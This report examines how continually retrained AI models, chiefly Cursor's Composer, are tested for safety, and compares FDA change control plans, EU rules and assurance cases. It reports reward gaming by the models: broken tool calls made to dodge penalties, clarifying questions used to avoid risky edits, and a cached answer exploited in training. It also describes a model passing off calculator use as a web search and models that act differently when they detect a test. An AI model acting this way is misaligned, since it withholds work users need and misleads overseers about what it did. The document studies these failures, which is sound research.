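Cursor ran A/B tests of the results on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The post gives no starting rates or sample sizes, so it is hard to judge how much the first two changes matter.

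### Broken tool calls that avoided a penalty

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of completing a task. Its attempts earn −0.4 on average, so training makes attempts less likely. The probabilities of its possible actions add up to 1, so the alternatives become more likely. One alternative is a broken call, which training cannot discourage because examples with broken calls are left out of the training data.

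Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples. It does not explain in its account how engineers found the fault, or whether they found it before or after deployment. The fault probably reached users, because the training data came from live sessions, so a habit could grow from one checkpoint to the next only if the versions in use already showed it.

### Questions that put off risky edits

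Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. It could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking a clarifying question instead, so it learned to ask questions when an edit was risky. Cursor wants the model to ask about ambiguous requests, but under this reward asking was always the safer choice, and without a correction the editing rate would have fallen steeply.

Cursor has not published the formula for this reward, but a simplified one for Tab shows how such an incentive works. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model earns more by showing nothing when p is below 25%.

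This was the intention for Tab. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Users lose little when Tab makes no suggestion, but someone who has asked an agent to change a program still needs the change if the agent does nothing.

Cursor says it caught this fault through monitoring and then changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate. It does not credit the evaluation suites, and it illustrates the problem with a chart of the editing rate over time. This suggests it caught the fault after deployment.

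One of the A/B measures, the share of edits that last, could have made the fault look like an improvement. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are easy and 20 are risky, and that 90% of edits last on the easy requests but only 40% on the risky ones. Overall, 80% of edits last. If the model answers every risky request with a question instead of an edit, the figure rises to 90%, even though the model now makes edits for only 80 of the 100 requests.

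### What Cursor tests before each release

The March post does not mention a safety test for each checkpoint. It names one suite, CursorBench, which consists of coding tasks from the company's own engineers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists five further evaluations for the next version of the model:

- how it handles ambiguous requests
- whether it follows instructions
- whether it avoids editing when the user has only asked a question
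- the quality of its code and comments
- how it responds to interruptions and feedback

None of these tests is described as checking whether Composer refuses to write malware or avoids destructive commands. The third would not have revealed the drop in editing either, because a model that never edits would pass it. The tests do run on a fixed copy of the production system, so they reproduce the conditions users meet.

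Cursor also monitors the agent in use. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes measuring how much of the agent's code remains after set periods and using a language model to judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied. Alerts go off when tool errors rise well above the usual rate for a given tool and model, which broken calls could cause. But users can report only the problems they notice, so code with a subtle security flaw may stay in a program for months and count as a success.

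Cursor's later post, *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026), describes neither safety tests nor training on live users. It does report new workarounds that the model found in simulated training. In one exercise, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. Monitoring tools revealed this.

By July, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The two have since built larger models together, and those do have safety results. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) covers hacking, biological weapons, self-harm and attempts to get around safeguards, and most of its results are for the final deployed checkpoint. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* also points to a card with safeguard evaluations. These cards cover named releases, not a series of checkpoints a few hours apart.

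### Five hours and a full safety evaluation

A five-hour cycle can produce 144 checkpoints in 30 days. The dates on the Grok 4.6 card suggest a much slower process for a major release. The model's newest training data came from June 2026 and the card appeared on August 12, so the remaining training and the evaluations together took at least six weeks, enough time for about 200 of Composer's cycles. Five days after publishing the card, SpaceXAI corrected several results, including those for self-harm and one hacking test. A model on Composer's schedule could have changed 24 times in those five days.

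More computers can shorten an evaluation by running its tests in parallel, but they cannot shorten a single long test. *From Memory to Guide* (2026) reports 78 runs of coding agents on 13 demanding tasks. The runs took 4.3 hours on average, and the longest took more than 12, long enough for two Composer cycles. These runs measured coding ability, but a safety test of equally long unattended work would presumably take as long.

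Small losses can also add up quickly. If each checkpoint were 0.1 percentage points worse than the last, chance variation would hide the change in any single comparison, but the loss over 30 days would be about 14 points. Cursor describes checking each new version only against the previous one. Also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed earlier version would require hundreds of tests, which raises the error-budget problem that self-modifying agents face.

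### Replaying past conversations to a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test that a developer could automate. It takes recent conversations with the current model, removes the last answer, and has the new model write a new one. Another model checks these answers for misbehaviour to forecast how often each kind will occur. After release, the same check on real conversations shows how accurate the forecast was.

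*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases where the rate of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 12 times. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused problems before, was right 7 times.

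The replayed conversations also looked real to the models. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all items in traditional evaluations. This matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

Overall, however, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming the old model's rates would continue. They were more accurate mainly for behaviours that had changed a lot. A five-hour update probably changes most rates very little, so replaying conversations after each one might add little information. Comparing the newest checkpoint with one from a month earlier would be more useful.

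The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a web search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real tools. This is a serious concern for coding agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task.

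OpenAI addressed this in a trial with 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. A language model imitated the tools, using a copy of the code and a database of earlier tool responses. The simulated sessions passed as real 49.5% of the time with this information and 11.6% of the time without it. If a judge could only guess, the expected rate would be 50%.

The method cannot reliably measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. It also replays only one response, so it does not show how a user would react or what the next checkpoint would learn from that reaction.

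### Forecasting where learning leads

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how users' reactions could weaken a coding assistant's safety training. In its example, some users object when the assistant refuses a request, many for legitimate reasons. If training rewards user satisfaction, the assistant gradually learns to refuse less often, even though no one is attacking it. Daily Dose of Data Science lists dissatisfied follow-up messages among the reactions that Cursor turns into rewards, so Composer could have a similar incentive, though Cursor has not reported that Composer refuses less often.

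Pacchiardi and colleagues propose looking for such changes in advance, in sandboxes where copies of a system learn over many sessions. Testers can write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they pause the learning and measure what the system can do and what it tends to do. They then use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a system's behaviour will change, based on its current state and next inputs.

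A sandbox for Composer would need simulated programmers who react like real ones. Cursor began training on live users because people are much harder to simulate than computers, so the sandbox would bring back the simulation error that the company was trying to avoid.

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge two deeper obstacles. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If a difference doubled with each update, it would be about 1,000 times larger after ten updates, or roughly two days of Composer's cycle, and a forecast further ahead would be useless. The other is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, called attractors, and its experience can determine which one it settles into. Every sandbox run might end in a harmless pattern while a rare series of inputs leads to a dangerous one. Sandbox runs can't rule out a dangerous pattern, however many there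 are, though a single run can be enough to reveal one. An attacker can also search for the inputs that lead to it.

No one knows how often these obstacles arise in practice. The researchers suggest designing systems to avoid them, for example with update rules that shrink small differences, limits on how much a system learns before testers recheck it, and circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable.

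Cursor trains one Composer model for everyone, which makes it easier to test than systems that learn separately for each user. But the company is exploring versions for particular organisations. A hundred of these, each updated every five hours, would produce 480 checkpoints a day.

### Memory that persists while the weights stay fixed

Testing each checkpoint does not cover what an agent stores between sessions. Zhao and colleagues found that notes from harmless tasks made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. Stored notes can also change an agent's capabilities. In *From Memory to Guide*, a coding agent's success rate on four long tasks rose from 29.9% with its ordinary skill files to 37.1% with a new way of using stored procedures.

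The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* explains why months of memory are hard to reproduce in a test. Testers can write a large set of artificial notes, but each real note affects what the agent does next and therefore what it records later. Testers could examine copies of deployed agents with their real memories, but doing this regularly would be expensive. A company might instead test the agent with an empty memory and hope that the results still apply once it has accumulated notes. If many copies of an agent share one memory, a harmful idea recorded by one can spread to the rest.

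Written notes have an advantage over weights because people and monitoring programs can read them. This lets a filter check what the agent kept as well as what it saw.

### Are small updates easier to correct?

Frequent updates are arguably safer than rare ones. When a small update causes a problem, engineers have few changes to examine, and returning to the previous day's version loses only a day of learning. Old versions need not take much space. During the training of Composer 2, which has about a trillion parameters, the changes from one step to the next compressed to a few gigabytes.

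Jackson and colleagues add that real users expose tricks that a simulated test would reward with a higher score, so each trick serves as a bug report. The essay on continual learning similarly argues that a developer that can retrain an agent quickly can also correct unsafe behaviour quickly, although methods that teach skills well may not work as well for values. It suggests including a little character training in each day's update.

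Cursor found and fixed both faults, which partly supports this view. But both made Composer less useful, which gave users a reason to complain. A checkpoint that became more willing to help with a cyberattack would please the users who asked for that help, and satisfaction scores might improve. Rollback also cannot restore a deleted database or undo a password leak, and if safety has declined gradually over hundreds of updates, there is no single bad checkpoint to remove.

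Feedback may also slow down. Composer's users currently react within about an hour of a suggested edit, but Cursor expects agents to work alone for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. Cursor might then release another checkpoint before learning much about the last one.

The essay on continual learning expects companies to keep their most freely learning agents internal and release snapshots only as fast as they can evaluate them thoroughly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests letting a deployed model change within a set distance of the version that testers evaluated, and evaluating it again if it drifts further. Cursor could measure that distance for Composer by the change in how often it refuses a fixed set of harmful requests. It could check every checkpoint this way and keep its five-hour cycle until the refusal rate moved too far, though the check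 would miss dangers outside those requests.

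## Medical devices approved together with their future changes

Medical regulators already let some AI systems change within limits agreed in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. However, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again, provided each new version passes the tests in the plan.

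The FDA proposed such plans for AI devices in 2019. Congress gave them a binding legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The agency published nonbinding final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current edition in August 2025.

### What a plan contains

According to the current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. FDA's 2024 edition explains these parts in detail:

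- **Description of modifications.** This lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also states how often changes will happen, whether people or software will install them, and whether every device will change in the same way.
- **Modification protocol.** This explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model.
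- **Impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others.

Under the 2024 guidance, manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Otherwise, small losses could pass every test while adding up, just as small steps used up the safety margin in the two-parameter example.

Section 515C guards against a similar drift between products. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a plan for future changes, they must compare their device with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes made under that plan.

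If a new version misses its pass marks and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the protocol should require the manufacturer to record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. One question in the guidance is whether there is a procedure for returning devices to an earlier version.

### Changes that still need a new submission

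A change needs no new submission if the plan lists it and the manufacturer follows the protocol. The FDA illustrates the limits with invented devices:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a set margin | Claiming to predict a crisis before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software | Use on phones whose cameras meet set specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
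| Ventilator software | Better settings for one group of patients at particular hospitals | The same change, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube checker | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting air around a lung |

In the first example, retraining gave the monitor an unplanned ability. The plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer could not advertise them. In the ventilator example, the plan included the change, but the manufacturer could not follow the agreed protocol.

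Changing the plan generally requires a new submission too. Departing from it without permission generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek a seizure or a court order.

### A lung-scan program and its second version

Fibresolve, a program made by the company Imvaria, analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It reports either that a scan suggests the disease or that the result is inconclusive. Clearance documents from the FDA (2025) show that Imvaria added a change plan in November 2025. The plan permits three kinds of change:

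- a new model architecture
- new training data
- extra inputs, such as age, sex and breathing-test results, alongside the original scans

Imvaria has since used the plan to develop a second version. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Imvaria staff, describes how it was tested. The new version adds a second neural network, which uses the scan together with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out). If any of these is missing, the program uses version 1.

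The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of those 83 that the program flagged, and specificity is the share of the other 217 that it left unflagged. The data also had to rule out a fall of 10 percentage points or more from version 1.

| Measure | Fixed threshold | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | above 30% | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
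| Specificity | above 80% | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

Version 2 passed. At the pessimistic ends of the 95% ranges, its sensitivity was 1.2 points lower than version 1's and its specificity was 0.5 points lower. The evidence that version 2 is better than version 1 is weak. They disagreed about only 10 patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

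The fixed thresholds limit later updates more than the 10-point margin does. Each version has to beat them by more than chance would explain. For sensitivity, a standard test at the 5% level requires at least 33 detections among the 83 patients. Version 1 detected 34, so a later version could miss only one more patient than version 1 did, no matter how many updates came in between.

Reusing the same 300 patients makes the comparison more precise, but over many updates the developers could come to favour changes that happen to suit those patients, and passing the test does not rule this out. Self-modifying agents that judged hundreds of edits on the same questions came to favour edits that happened to suit those questions. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this problem.

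The scans also date from 2005 to 2018. In its summary of the original authorisation, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, FDA warned that results on these scans might not hold for modern equipment. It also disagreed with the original study's targets, which compared the device's sensitivity with that of an expert panel that found only 13% of cases, and its specificity with a fixed 80%. FDA authorised the device because it saw a small probable benefit, and required a further study on modern scans.

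Fibresolve is meant for scans made in thin slices. Among the 137 patients with such scans, version 2's specificity was 84.5%, but the 95% range extends down to 76.0%, below the threshold for the whole group.

### Few plans, and mostly locked devices

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. For 72% of the plans, the public documents covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would learn of updates.

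*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both counts were right, 2023 and 2025 together would have had only 15 plans, so the studies may have counted plans or devices differently.

When the FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning they did not learn during use. That report predates many of the current plans, so it does not show whether any authorised device learns continuously today. Fibresolve changes in separate, tested versions.

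The FDA does not rule out continuous learning, whereas the draft aviation standard excludes learning in flight. The FDA's 2024 guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, including changes that differ between hospitals or patients. The agency says it will consider plans for devices that make such changes, and suggests that manufacturers limit what automatic updates may do.

### Substantial modification under European law

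The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. Before a provider puts a high-risk AI system on the market, the system must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A later change requires a new assessment if it is a substantial modification, meaning that the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, changes that the provider defined in advance and included in its technical documentation are exempt, but the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be.

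The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. For example, a hospital program that wrongly rates some patients as low risk may lead doctors to test them less often. If the program then learns from the test results, the small number of disease cases found in that group will reinforce the error.

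Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk rules start to apply to AI in medical devices in August 2027, so they do not yet apply in December 2026. EU medical device law already applies and can require a new assessment when a device is updated. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the resulting cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell models that never change. The reform would add change plans to that law.

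Rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is a poor guide to safety. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, full training on 100 harmless examples badly weakened refusals while using a tiny fraction of that computing power.

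### When AI developers test an updated model again

Leading AI developers have used accumulated change to decide when to retest their models under their safety policies. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power or every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents.

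Such triggers can catch gradual change, but a model can still change a great deal between assessments. Cursor's coding assistant, on its five-hour cycle, would produce almost 900 checkpoints in six months. The policies also concentrated on dangerous capabilities, which tend to grow with computing power, but a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests can change much faster.

### Can a plan foresee what learning will do?

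The main argument for approving changes in advance is that delaying them also harms patients. A fixed model becomes less accurate as patients, equipment and medical practice change. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that improvements could previously take years to reach an authorised product. Dabek and colleagues say the low use of change plans may be a missed opportunity to improve devices.

Critics answer that a plan covers only the changes a manufacturer can anticipate when applying for approval. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes this as a serious limit for innovative AI devices, because their useful changes are often hard to predict. The FDA accepts the limit and recommends that plans contain only a few specific changes that manufacturers can test.

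A plan doesn't have to predict how retraining will alter a model's weights, because the manufacturer tests the result. This testing works for a device like Fibresolve, which gives one of two answers about one disease. It is much less reassuring for a general-purpose model, because an update could change behaviour that no one thought to test.

Small changes can also add up within a plan. Manufacturers can limit this by comparing each version with the original and holding it to fixed thresholds, but only for the qualities they measure. A slow decline in another quality could go unnoticed. The FDA does not intend to review changes again if they follow the plan, so finding such a decline depends largely on monitoring after release.

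Systems that learn separately for each user raise a further problem. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes an insurance agent whose use of a model gradually teaches it to discriminate illegally. The original developer had prevented this, and a software company had adapted the model for insurers. The insurance agent probably lacked the skill to detect the change, and the developer, which had that skill, no longer controlled the model. Regulators could monitor each user's copy, but Wilf-Townsend warns that this could threaten privacy. They could also limit how developers let models learn, which is closer to a change plan.

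### Assurance cases that change with the system

A plan specifies which tests to run after an update, but the manufacturer also has to know which of its earlier safety claims still hold. Engineers often set out such claims in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. Keeping the case up to date is expensive and mostly manual.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a way to automate part of this:

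1. Engineers label each claim with its evidence, the assumptions behind it and the estimated cost of renewing the evidence.
2. While the system runs, monitors reopen a claim if an assumption fails or if confidence in the claim drops below a set level, such as 95%.
3. After an update, the engineers use these links to sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain.
4. They renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims. Software can repeat the cheaper checks, while people review the most critical claims.

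Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility. It slows down when radiation passes one threshold, stops at a higher one, and ends its mission if the battery runs low. If an update made the robot use more power, the claim about the battery would need new evidence, but the proof that the robot visits the points in the right order might still hold. This is incremental re-verification applied to a whole safety argument, and it depends on engineers having recorded every relevant link.

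Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment. Their software rewrites the argument automatically when results from one of their two verification tools change, but engineers have to link changes from the other by hand. The robot does not learn, so the example does not show whether the method could keep up with a system whose parameters change every few hours.

Other researchers have built parts of such a system for machine learning in general. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of tools that monitor models, record where their data came from and check compliance. Some tools can automatically block an update that misses a safety threshold. Many of the studies offered only designs or prototypes, and few tested their tools in realistic use. The tools rarely added what monitors found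 after release to the evidence a company would show a regulator.
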